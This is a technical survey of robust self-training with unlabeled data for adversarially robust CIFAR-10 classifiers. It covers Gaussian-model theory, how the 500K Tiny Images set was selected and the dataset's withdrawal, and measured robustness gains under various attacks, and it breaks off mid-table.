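Nobody can calculate how many images a Wide ResNet needs to become robust, so the theory of robust self-training starts from a classification task simple enough that a classifier's error has an exact formula. Schmidt et al. introduced this task to prove that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy. According to Carmon et al., it was the only known task with such a proven gap in 2019. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. used the same task to prove that the extra examples do not need labels.

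### The model

An "image" x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average image of the first class is μ and that of the second is −μ. Each image is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every coordinate:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate, collected in a vector θ, and predicts the sign of θᵀx. Only the direction of θ matters, because doubling all the weights changes no sign. For clean images the best choice is θ = μ, so learning amounts to finding the direction of μ. A simple rule is to flip the images of the second class and average everything:

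$$\hat\theta_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

Carmon and colleagues set the parameters as follows:

$$\|\mu\|^2 = d, \qquad \sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}, \qquad \epsilon < \tfrac12, \qquad \sqrt{d/n_0} \gg 1/\epsilon^2$$

A typical coordinate of μ then has magnitude about 1, and ε is roughly the share of this signal that an attacker can remove. About n₀ labeled images are enough for useful clean accuracy, so a larger n₀ makes the problem harder. The last condition means that there are far more coordinates than labels. It also guarantees that the classifier θ = μ is almost perfect, with or without an attack.

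### The robust error of a linear classifier

On real networks PGD has to search for a damaging perturbation, but here the best attack is obvious. The attacker moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the score yθᵀx. This lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Without an attack, the score is Gaussian with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the classifier errs when it falls below zero. The robust error is therefore

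$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu - \epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The term θᵀμ measures how well the weights line up with the true signal, ε‖θ‖₁ is the damage from the attack, and σ‖θ‖ is the effect of the noise in the test image. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error.

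Robustness is expensive because of how the attack term grows. Write s for the ratio θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖). Clean accuracy is 84% when s is 1 and 99% when s is 2.3, whatever the dimension. The attack subtracts up to ε√d/σ = ε(d/n₀)^{1/4} from s, and this amount increases with d. Averaging n labeled images gives approximately

$$\frac{1}{s^2} \approx \frac{n_0}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{n_0}{d}}$$

so s grows like √(n/n₀) until it nears its ceiling. It catches up with the attack when n is about n₀·ε²√(d/n₀). In high dimension that is far more than n₀.

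### Why no other learning method escapes

A cleverer rule than averaging might need fewer labels, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that it cannot need many fewer. In Carmon and colleagues' notation, for every learning algorithm,

$$n \le n_0\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb E\,[\mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}}] \ge \tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1d\Big)$$

A classifier that gives every image the same label has a robust error of one half, and a classifier learned from fewer than this number of labels does practically no better. The theorem averages over randomly drawn means μ because a learner that already knew μ would need no data.

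The proof assumes that each coordinate of μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After a few very noisy images, the best estimate of each coordinate is still close to zero. As long as all d estimates are smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate of μ from every image of the first class and add it to every image of the second. Given only the training data, the attacked images of the two classes then have the same distribution, so the learner can only guess. The attacker does not need to know the classifier.

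### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Self-training needs only the averaging rule. The teacher is the average of n labeled images. It assigns each of ñ unlabeled images the pseudo-label ỹ = sign(θ̂ᵀx̃), and the student is the average of the products ỹx̃. No step involves an attack, because in this task a sufficiently accurate estimate of μ is already robust. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues is that with at least n₀ labels,

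$$\tilde n \ge 288\, n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb E\,[\mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}}] \le 10^{-3}$$

provided that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds some fixed constant. For true labels they prove the same guarantee with 4 in place of 288. Apart from that constant factor, unlabeled images are as good as labeled ones once the first n₀ labels are there.

To see why the teacher's mistakes do so little harm, substitute x̃ = yμ + z into the student's average:

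$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \gamma\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i z_i, \qquad \gamma = \text{share correct} - \text{share wrong}$$

Each correct pseudo-label adds μ and each wrong one subtracts it, so a teacher with accuracy a leaves about (2a − 1)μ, which is shorter than μ but points the same way. The second term is noise that shrinks as the number of images grows.

The noise in an image helps determine its pseudo-label, so the two are not independent. But the teacher uses only the image's component along θ̂ to assign the label. Noise in the other d − 1 directions does not affect the pseudo-label and averages out just as it would with true labels. Only the noise along θ̂ leaves a lasting bias, which hardly matters because it is confined to one of billions of directions.

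The signal shrinks by a factor of 2a − 1, so the noise has to shrink by the same factor, and this takes more images:

$$\tilde n \approx \frac{n}{(2a-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of true labels that would give the same result. With a 96% accurate teacher, the student needs only 18% more pseudo-labeled examples than n, but with a 60% accurate teacher it needs 25 times as many. At 50% accuracy the pseudo-labels carry no information about the classes, and below 50% the student learns to swap the two classes.

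Uesato and colleagues proved a version that needs only one labeled image. If σ is at most d^{1/4}/32, that image and about ε²√d unlabeled ones, up to a constant factor, give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. One label is enough because the task is much less noisy than the one in Carmon and colleagues' theorem, and a teacher trained on one image is already over 99% accurate. In the notation of that theorem, n₀ would be about one millionth. Carmon and colleagues' proof allows a teacher that mislabels a third of the images, so it is better evidence that self-training tolerates wrong labels. Theorists still use the Gaussian model. *Robust Alignment* (2026) extends Uesato and colleagues' estimator and again finds that on the order of √d unlabeled points close the gap.

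### A worked example

If n₀ = 10, d = 10¹¹, ε = 0.2 and every coordinate of μ is 1, then σ = (10¹²)^{1/4} = 1,000. In each coordinate, the noise is 1,000 times as large as the signal and 5,000 times as large as the attack, so the signal and the attack matter only when added up over the whole image.

With ten labels, the noise in each coordinate of the teacher's average is 1,000/√10, or about 316, so the length of θ̂ is about 10⁸. The mean score is θ̂ᵀμ ≈ 10¹¹, and its standard deviation is 1,000 × 10⁸, which is also 10¹¹. So s is 1 and clean accuracy is 84%. The attack lowers the score by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 5 × 10¹². This is 50 times the mean score, so the teacher's robust accuracy is practically zero.

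For the student, 2a − 1 is 0.68, and 1/0.68² is about 2.1. The exact error formula gives these results:

| Training data | s | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true labels (the teacher) | 1 | 84% | 0% |
| 26,100 true labels | 50 | 100% | about 50% |
| 29,000 true labels | 53 | 100% | over 99% |
| 56,000 pseudo-labels | 50 | 100% | about 50% |
| 62,000 pseudo-labels | 53 | 100% | over 99% |

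Robust accuracy rises steeply once s reaches the size of the attack term. A simpler calculation replaces ‖θ‖₁ with its largest possible value, √d‖θ‖. Under this calculation, about 42,000 true labels or 90,000 pseudo-labels guarantee a robust accuracy of at least 50%, and the ratio between the two is the same.

The general theorems are much looser than this calculation. The lower bound rules out success only up to 197 labels, and the self-training theorem's guarantee requires ñ to be 11.5 million images. The theorems are useful for showing how the amount of data required grows with the dimension, but their constants are not reliable estimates.

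### Finding the direction without any labels

Zhai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without pseudo-labels. The unlabeled images form two clusters, around μ and −μ, so they vary most along the line between the clusters. Principal component analysis finds this direction v by maximising the sum of (vᵀx̃)² over the unlabeled images. Labels are needed only to determine which end of the line belongs to which class, and one labeled image is enough for that.

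Their theorem uses a number of unlabeled images proportional to d, compared with √d for self-training. In the worked example, √d is about 316,000 and d is a hundred billion. The difference may come from the proof, since the theorem shows only that this many images are enough. Carmon and colleagues note that principal component analysis and expectation-maximisation also work in their setting. Their own procedure resembles two steps of expectation-maximisation.

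### How much carries over to photographs

The gap between the labels needed for clean and robust accuracy is large only when the dimension is huge. With n₀ = 10 and ε = 0.2 as before, but with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the averaging rule needs about 80 labels for 99% clean accuracy and about 190 for 99% robust accuracy, compared with 54 and 29,000 in the worked example. The lower bound for all algorithms exceeds ten labels only when d is above roughly 140 million, and at d = 3,072 it does not rule out that a single label is enough. The theorem therefore cannot directly explain why adversarial training on CIFAR-10 generalises badly. It shows that a large gap is possible, but the evidence that photographs have one comes from experiments.

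The model also overstates the benefit of self-training. Because the teacher's mistakes are nearly random, the student needs few pseudo-labels to correct them. In the worked example, about 120 from the 84% teacher are enough for a student with 99% clean accuracy. Real networks don't show such large gains. When Carmon and colleagues trained a standard student on their 500,000 pseudo-labeled images, its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than the teacher's. A teacher that mistakes one unusual truck for a car will probably do the same with similar trucks, so its mistakes form a pattern that the student can learn. The formula 1/(2a − 1)² is best read as a measure of how much more data is needed when mistakes are random.

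A linear classifier is also sufficient because the two classes mirror each other around zero. Carmon and colleagues' guarantees hold for any ratio of class sizes. But in this model any classifier with a high enough s is both accurate and robust, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled images come from the same distribution, although Carmon and colleagues prove another version with irrelevant images mixed in.

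Schmidt and colleagues use a second model to show that the amount of labeled data needed for robustness depends on the form of the data. Each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One labeled image again gives a clean error of at most 1%, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying removes the need for these extra images, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a sign. More data also does not always help robust models catch up with standard ones, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap.

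### Guarantees for other distributions

Zhai and colleagues also proved a bound that does not assume Gaussian data. For any classifier f, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{robust}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb P\big[\exists\, x' \text{ within the limit}: f(x')\ne f(x)\big] \;+\; \hat R(f) \;+\; \text{complexity terms}$$

The first term is the stability part of the error, R̂ is the ordinary error on the labeled images, and the complexity terms are the standard ones from learning theory. But the stability part is defined over the whole distribution of images, and the bound does not give the number of unlabeled images needed to make it small. The bound alone therefore does not prove that unlabeled images are as useful as labeled ones.

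Najafi and colleagues bound the error under their stronger attacker, who shifts the whole distribution. The bound holds when the labeled share of the data exceeds a threshold they call the minimal supervision ratio, which depends on the set of classifiers and on the data. A parameter of the method can lower this threshold arbitrarily, but doing so loosens the bound. The same parameter controls how the method guesses missing labels. Optimistic settings favor labels that fit the current classifier, as self-training does, while pessimistic settings favor labels that fit it badly. They find that pessimism is necessary when the set of classifiers suits the data very poorly. They also note that unlabeled data is useless for classification without some assumption linking images to labels.

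Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) report a less favourable result in *Unlabeled Data Help*. In their setting, ordinary unlabeled examples do not change the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method can approach the best possible robust error in the worst case. Such examples can improve the error only by a constant factor. Unlabeled examples help more when they come with additional attributes, which a model can learn to predict before it sees any labels.

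Their simulation used Gaussian data in five dimensions with 100 labeled examples. Adversarial training on these alone gave a robust error 0.96 percentage points above the lowest possible. Adding 20,000 examples with pseudo-labels from a standard teacher reduced this gap only to 0.91 points, whereas using true labels for the same examples reduced it to 0.05. A method that used two additional attributes to make better pseudo-labels had a gap of 0.21 points.

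This does not contradict the theorem of Carmon and colleagues. Xing and colleagues assume far more examples than dimensions, while the theorem concerns the opposite extreme. With only five dimensions, the direction in which the teacher is biased matters a great deal, and the student presumably ends up close to the teacher's decision boundary. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, fits neither extreme. On a small real task, telling men from women in yearbook portraits with at most 100 labels, Xing and colleagues did find that pseudo-labeled images improved robust accuracy.

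Carmon and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether enough unlabeled data would always close the gap between standard and robust learning. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) gives the most general answer. PAC learning theory is the study of how many examples guarantee a small error with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. The standard measure of a set of classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest number of images that the set can label in every possible way. Attias and colleagues use a stricter version, VC_U, which also requires the classifier to give the same label to all allowed perturbations of each image. VC_U is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

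Their algorithm closely resembles robust self-training. The main difference is that, while the teacher is being trained, its prediction counts as a mistake if a perturbation could change it. The student then learns from the pseudo-labeled images alone, with any robust supervised method.

Suppose some classifier in the set has zero robust error, and the final robust error should be at most κ. The teacher needs labels roughly in proportion to VC_U/κ to reach a clean error of κ/3. The perfect classifier then disagrees with at most a fraction κ/3 of the pseudo-labels. A good robust learner trained on these pseudo-labels comes within another κ/3 of the perfect classifier, and switching back to true labels adds at most a final κ/3. This takes about as many unlabeled images as a supervised method would need labeled ones, so the total amount of data stays about the same, but most of it no longer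 needs labels. For some sets of classifiers, the reduction in labels is unlimited. In this theory, ordinary non-robust learning has no such reduction. With a standard teacher, as in robust self-training, the number of labels depends on the VC dimension, which is larger than VC_U.

If even the best classifier has a robust error ρ above zero, the three errors add up to 3ρ + κ. Reducing the error to ρ + κ can take as many labels as fully supervised learning, even if the distribution of unlabeled images is known exactly. Attias and colleagues prove that an error close to 1.5ρ is sometimes unavoidable with only about VC_U labels. The best achievable factor, between 1.5 and 3, is unknown. The factor matters for CIFAR-10, where the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard still fails on about a quarter of the test images. If ρ were that high, the guarantee would allow an error of 75%.

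## How the 500,000 Tiny Images were selected

Most of the theorems assume that the extra images come from the same distribution as the original data, but nobody had another half a million such images for CIFAR-10. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. therefore used classifiers to pick suitable images from 80 Million Tiny Images (80M-TI).

### The collection behind CIFAR-10

In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many images a computer would need to recognise a new one just by finding similar ones. To collect them, they searched seven image search engines for each non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. They removed duplicates found under the same word and images of a single flat colour, which left the 79,302,017 images of 80M-TI, under 75,062 words.

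Storing so many pictures at full size was impractical, so Torralba and colleagues shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. They had tested how well people recognise scenes at that size. Six participants sorted colour pictures into 15 categories, such as "kitchen" and "coast", and got more than 80% right, only about 7% worse than at full resolution.

Each image in 80M-TI is labeled only with the search term used to find it, and this label is often wrong. Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 images by hand. Beyond about the hundredth result for a word, only around 44% of the images showed what the word names. Labels were more accurate for specific words than for general ones.

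Uesato and colleagues point out that the people who picked CIFAR-10's images from 80M-TI not only sorted them into ten classes but also rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one instance of the object. Unlabeled images from 80M-TI have not gone through this check, so they differ from CIFAR-10 even when they show an animal or vehicle from one of the ten classes.

Such images are also rare. Carmon and colleagues counted 78,712,306 images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10, which leaves about 590,000 images, fewer than 1% of the collection, whose search words do. Even among these, the search word was only a weak sign that the image showed one of the ten classes.

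### Selection with an eleventh class

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has to put every image into one of ten classes, even an image of a teapot, and it may do so with high confidence. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. As examples of this class, they used a million random images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10. Some of these were probably mislabeled, because a search engine can return a picture of a car or a dog for another word.

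The classifier used to select the images was a WRN-28-10, and each training batch had 128 images from CIFAR-10 and 128 from the random million. A batch held about 13 images of each CIFAR-10 class but 128 of the eleventh, so Carmon and colleagues multiplied the loss on the eleventh class by 0.1 to balance them. They trained for 117,000 updates, but the network got worse at telling the two sources apart towards the end, so they kept an earlier version. It was 93.8% accurate on a mixture of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 new random ones.

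They then removed from 80M-TI CIFAR-10 itself and anything too similar to a test image, which left 65,807,640 candidates. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that the selecting classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence.

Ranking the candidates by confidence matters more than the classifier's 93.8% accuracy. If the classifier wrongly accepted 6% of the candidates and Carmon and colleagues had kept everything it accepted, they would have let in about 4 million irrelevant images, eight times the size of the final set. Instead, they kept only the images it was most confident about, about one candidate in 130. This also favours typical, easy pictures, which the teacher probably labels more accurately than other web pictures of the same classes, but which may add less variety to the training set.

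Carmon and colleagues trained the teacher separately from the selecting classifier, on CIFAR-10 alone, so the two networks can disagree. If the selecting classifier picks an image as a deer and the teacher labels it a horse, the student trains on "horse". The teacher also has no eleventh class, so a teapot selected by mistake still gets one of the ten pseudo-labels.

### Selection by search word

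For each CIFAR-10 class, Uesato and colleagues kept only the images whose search word was the class name or a word that WordNet lists as a kind of it, such as a breed of dog. About 2 million images remained, but they were spread very unevenly across the classes, with a million under "dog" and only about 50,000 under "deer" or "frog". This is probably because Torralba and colleagues had collected at most 3,000 images per word. A million dog images would require more than 330 words, and English has far fewer words for kinds of frog.

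Uesato and colleagues then scored each image with a standard ten-class WRN-28-10 that had 96.0% clean accuracy. They dropped an image if the network gave the class matching its search word a probability of 0.5 or less. From the rest, they took the highest-scoring images in each class to make sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images, called 80m@100K, 80m@200K and 80m@500K. For the largest set, some classes had fewer than 50,000 images above the threshold, so they repeated randomly chosen images until the classes were equal in size.

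An image needs two fairly independent signs of relevance to get into one of Uesato and colleagues' 80m@N sets, but only one to get into Carmon and colleagues' 500K set. If a search for "plaything" returned a photograph of a toy truck, Uesato and colleagues' procedure would exclude it because "plaything" is not a kind of truck. Carmon and colleagues' procedure doesn't use the search word, so the photograph can enter the set if it looks enough like a truck. If a search for "frog" returned a diagram of a pond, the diagram would pass Uesato and colleagues' word filter, but it would probably be excluded because the ten-class network would give "frog" a low probability.

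| | Carmon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search words | Only for choosing examples of the eleventh class | Class name or a kind of it |
| Selecting classifier | 11 classes | 10 classes |
| Rule | 50,000 most confident per class | Probability above 0.5, then the highest-scoring per class |
| Classes with too few images | Lower-ranked images fill the quota | Repeated images fill the quota |
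| Similarity to test images | Pixel distance | Distance between GIST features |
| Images removed as too similar | About 13.5 million | About 1 million |

Despite the stricter filter, UAT++ did worse with the largest set, 80m@500K, than with 80m@200K. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of out-of-distribution images.

### Copies of the test images

CIFAR-10 came from 80M-TI, so its test images are in the collection too. Deleting those 10,000 files is not enough, because other copies may remain. Torralba and colleagues removed duplicates only within each word, since finding them across words was too difficult, so a photograph of a frog may appear again under "amphibian". Another search engine may also have found the same photograph at a different size or crop, and its pixels will not match exactly after shrinking.

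In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates of test images. When they later removed near-duplicates too, they found that their earlier robust accuracies had been about 0.5 to 2 points too high across all experiments. A network is more likely to withstand an attack on an image it has trained on. If it were robust on 80% of such images and 60% of new ones, training on near-copies of 5% of the test images would raise its measured robust accuracy by one point. The advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training is also only about one point, so differences this small are hard to trust when the methods used differently cleaned image sets.

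To find near-copies of test images, Uesato and colleagues used the GIST features supplied with 80M-TI, which are short numerical summaries of each picture's overall layout. They removed every image whose features were within a distance of 0.28 of a test image's features. They then checked for missed copies by looking at the nearest neighbours of randomly drawn images.

Carmon and colleagues removed any image within a Euclidean pixel distance of 2000/255 of a test image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This distance corresponds to a typical difference of 36 out of 255 levels per value, and is about four and a half times the length of the largest perturbation the usual attacker may make. The rule removed 17% of the collection, or more than 1,300 images for every test image, so most of the removed images cannot have been copies. Many were presumably plain pictures, such as a small object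 on a white background, which are close to each other in pixel distance whatever the object is.

Carmon and colleagues looked at images just outside the margin and confirmed that they were substantially different from the test images. Pixel distance can still miss copies, since one that is mirrored or shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original. GIST features should tolerate small shifts better. A few such copies may have stayed in the 500K set, but the margin is so wide that inflation as large as Uesato and colleagues found seems unlikely.

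Carmon and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test images, mixed with random images, to decide which version of the selecting classifier to keep. The choice depended on how well each version distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images, not the ten classes from each other, so it can hardly have affected the student's measured robustness.

### Wrong frogs and hidden labels

Carmon and colleagues printed a random sample of the 500K set in their paper and noted that many of the "frog" and "deer" images show neither frogs nor deer. Uesato and colleagues had found few images of these same two classes by search word. Tiny Images probably does not contain 50,000 recognisable frogs, but Carmon and colleagues took that many images for every class, so they had to fill the rest of the frog class with the classifier's next-best matches.

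"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" estimates that 90% to 95% of the images are relevant, so 25,000 to 50,000 are not. If all of these were in the "frog" and "deer" classes, between a quarter and a half of the images in those two classes would be irrelevant. The estimate is rough, since nobody labeled the whole set by hand.

They could probably have built a cleaner set by tuning the selecting classifier, but they give two reasons for not doing so. First, including some irrelevant images makes the experiment more like other applications, where perfect filtering is unlikely. Second, they wanted a fair comparison with the published TRADES model, so they gave the selecting classifier no better architecture or training method than the student. The second reason is a good one, because some of the student's gain might otherwise have come from a much stronger selecting classifier instead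 of from the unlabeled images.

A more basic objection is that, although the images have no human labels, the classifier that selected them learned from all 50,000 labels of the CIFAR-10 training set. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their experiment with fewer labels, in which they trained the teacher on as few as 2,000 labeled images but still used the same 500,000 selected images. The result therefore shows how well the method works with few labels when someone has already collected relevant images. The researchers expected similar results from a selecting classifier trained on fewer labels, because their students tolerated a moderate share of irrelevant images, but they did not test this.

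The same objection applies to Uesato and colleagues. They call 80M-TI "uncurated", which is true of the whole collection but not of 80m@200K, the subset they used as unlabeled images when they trained a network with 4,000 labels. A classifier with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already filtered those images, and ordinary training needs far more than 4,000 labels to reach that accuracy. WordNet's creators had also sorted the search words into categories such as kinds of dog and kinds of truck.

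For a new task, selecting the unlabeled images is therefore an extra stage of robust self-training, and it needs labels too. On CIFAR-10, the labels that train the teacher are enough. On a task with very few labels, both the selecting classifier and the teacher would be weaker, and they would probably make similar mistakes. The problem doesn't arise on SVHN because all of its extra images show digits.

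### A rebuilt set

Gowal and colleagues rebuilt the set in 2020. They say they changed only the classifier in Carmon and colleagues' process, but they scored the images with a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, which suggests that they did not use the eleventh class. This classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.86%. They again removed duplicates of the test images and took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class.

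With plain adversarial training, the rebuilt set raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.12%, measured with a combination of AutoAttack's PGD variants and MultiTargeted. Clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point. The 0.71-point gain in robust accuracy is nearly three times the variation between repeated runs, so it is probably not due to chance.

The source of the gain is harder to identify because the new classifier changed which images were in the set and may also have changed their pseudo-labels. Gowal and colleagues mention the pseudo-labeling classifiers as an example of a small difference that can matter, but they did not train on the old images with new labels, or on the new images with labels from the old teacher. Less strict removal of near-copies could also produce a gain of this size. This is less likely because they describe the process as identical, though they do not give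 a distance threshold.

The experiment suggests that the eleventh class was not essential. A ten-class network may be confident about some images outside its classes, such as teapots, but apparently not about enough of them to displace the real trucks and horses at the top of the ranking.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Torralba and colleagues sent WordNet's nouns to the search engines automatically, and WordNet includes racist and misogynistic slurs. For twelve years, 80M-TI therefore contained pictures, many of them of people, with slurs as their labels. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) documented this in *Large image datasets*, where they counted the images under several offensive words and printed examples from one of the classes with the word censored. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes samples of the first 25 images from each of four such classes and notes that the labels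 remained uncensored in the dataset until its withdrawal.

Researchers had already criticised ImageNet for the same reason, and its curators had concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories of people should remain. According to Prabhu and Birhane, nobody had audited 80M-TI. They also objected to the pictures themselves. Torralba and colleagues had reported that 23% of the images, or about 18 million, have people in them, and Prabhu and Birhane list the number of images taken with consent as zero.

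The curators at MIT withdrew the dataset within days of the first press reports. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reported on 1 July that it was offline, and Prabhu and Birhane added a footnote to their paper linking to the curators' notice. On 13 July, Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credited Birhane's study with the withdrawal. The foundation funds the research centre where she worked.

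In the notice, the curators apologised and explained why they would not try to clean the collection. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes them as saying that the dataset is too large, at 80 million images, and the images so small, at 32 by 32 pixels, that people can have difficulty recognising the content. Even inspecting every image by hand would not guarantee that all the offensive ones were gone. This is compatible with the 2008 experiment, in which people recognised most of the small pictures but not all. The curators said they would not put the dataset back online, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

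### The 500K set after the withdrawal

Carmon and colleagues had released the 500K set separately on GitHub and on CodaLab, a site for sharing experiments, and Uesato and colleagues had put the 80m@N sets on GitHub. Closing MIT's page removed none of these copies. The October 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues cites the GitHub copy of the 500K set as its source of extra images and adds the rebuilt sets, although the team may have run some of the experiments before the withdrawal. It is unclear how available the 500K set still was in 2025 and 2026, or how many researchers still trained on it.

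The full collection is also still available online. *Tiny Images Dataset*, an undated listing on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents that credits the dataset to Fergus, Torralba and Freeman, offers an image file of 243.62 gigabytes, the space that 79,302,017 uncompressed pictures of this size take up. After the makers of the face collections DukeMTMC and MegaFace took them down, several datasets derived from them likewise remained accessible and in use.

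Read literally, the curators' request to delete all copies covers the 500K set, since all its images come from 80M-TI. It would also cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 is still the standard benchmark in this field. However, people looked at every CIFAR-10 image before including it, while the 500K images were selected only by classifiers.

The 500K set does not carry over the offensive labels, because Carmon and colleagues did not use search words to label the images. Each image instead has one of ten harmless pseudo-labels. But the set may still include images from the offensive classes, with a pseudo-label such as "deer". If 23% of the irrelevant images show people, as in 80M-TI as a whole, the set contains roughly 6,000 to 11,500 of these images, plus any relevant images that also show people, such as riders or dog owners.

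Prabhu and Birhane argue that the wrong done in collecting such pictures also taints the models trained on them, which they compare to jewelry made with blood diamonds. Relabeling the images does not resolve this objection, because it is about consent, and it would apply to the published robust networks as well as to the images. The practical danger is smaller than with ImageNet, where Prabhu and Birhane could use reverse image search to find the names of people in compromising photographs. Most tiny images show too little detail for that, though Torralba and colleagues cite studies in which people could recognise faces at 16 by 16 pixels.

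The curators' main reason for not cleaning 80M-TI was its size, which is much less of an obstacle for the derived set. At one image per second, a person would need two and a half years without a break to view the whole collection, but only about 139 hours to view 500,000 images. A small team could remove the recognisable people, and many of the images wrongly labelled as frogs, in a week.

Any such cleaning would make new results harder to compare with old ones, because Gowal and colleagues changed robust accuracy by 0.71 points just by choosing the images with a different classifier. Researchers reproducing the 2019 and 2020 results therefore have a reason to keep the original set. Those training a new network can use other images and retrain the older method on them for comparison.

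## Measured gains in robustness

Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and the 500K set together. The network classified 62.5% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with the usual limit of 8/255. The published TRADES model, the best earlier network without extra images, scored 55.4% under the same attack. The new network's clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%.

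### The original comparison

Carmon and colleagues used a PGD attack, with settings chosen to lower their own student's accuracy as much as possible. It takes 40 steps of size 0.01 from each of five random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if the student classifies it correctly at every step. Increasing the number of starting points to 20 changed little, leaving robust accuracy at 62.3%. The researchers did not tune the attack against the TRADES model, so the comparison probably doesn't favor the student. Repeating the student's training three times gave results within about 0.2 points of each other.

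| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST student | 500,000 unlabeled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial pre-training | ImageNet, labeled | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 unlabeled | 96.4% | 0% |

Ordinary self-training used the same images and pseudo-labels but no attack during training, so the extra images give no robustness by themselves.

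Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained their network adversarially on labeled ImageNet images. Carmon and colleagues consider it less directly comparable because both the extra data and the training method differ. Its score also fell to 52.9% under an attack with 1,000 random starts, run on a tenth of the test set.

The student and the TRADES model scored almost the same under the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older optimisation method, with 64.9% for the student and 65.0% for the TRADES model. But PGD lowered the TRADES model's accuracy almost ten points further, so the Carlini-Wagner attack had missed many perturbations that fool that model. A network's robustness should therefore be judged by its lowest score under any attack. Carmon and colleagues also compared the two networks under PGD at limits from about 2/255 to 10/255, and the student was more robust at all of them.

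### What stronger attacks did to the numbers

Accuracy under a PGD attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so better attacks could have reduced or erased these gains. Uesato and colleagues tested this on their best network, a WRN-106-8 with 86.46% clean accuracy, trained with UAT++ on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 unlabeled images.

| Attack | Steps per image | UAT++ | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
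| Gradient-sign attack | 20 | 63.65% | 57.11% |
| PGD with 20 random starts | 4,000 | 61.10% | Not reported |
| MultiTargeted with 20 random starts per class | About 36,000 | 56.30% | 52.58% |

MultiTargeted finds more perturbations because it tries every wrong class. An ordinary margin attack on a picture of a truck raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently highest, say "car". It may reach the limit before "car" overtakes "truck", even though "ship", which started lower, could have overtaken "truck" within the same limit.

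UAT++'s lead over TRADES fell from 6.54 points under the weakest attack to 3.72 under the strongest. With a 34-layer network, the same depth as the TRADES model, the lead fell from 5.07 points to 0.77. Anyone relying on the 20-step results alone would greatly overestimate the benefit of UAT++.

Carmon and colleagues' student lost less accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 59.53%, three points below the tuned PGD score. According to Gowal and colleagues, the best network without extra data before their own was a WRN-34-20, which scored 53.74% under AutoAttack with about five times as many parameters as the student. Robust self-training therefore kept an advantage of nearly six points under the better test.

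The UAT++ networks may have lost more accuracy because Uesato and colleagues trained them with a margin attack, which can partly mask the gradients that weaker attacks follow. In the researchers' own tests for masking, a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, which was evidence against masking. But on some of the images that only MultiTargeted could break, PGD's results varied between random starts, and the researchers took this as evidence of masking on those images.

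### How much of the gain comes from the images

The models in the 2019 comparisons with TRADES differed in several ways, including the network and the training schedule. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a network of the student's size, a WRN-28-10, without extra images, using the TRADES settings and early stopping. It reached 54.1% accuracy under their tuned attack, 8.4 points below the student.

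Gowal and colleagues made cleaner comparisons by training the same network with and without the extra images:

| Training method | Network | Test | Without extra images | With extra images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
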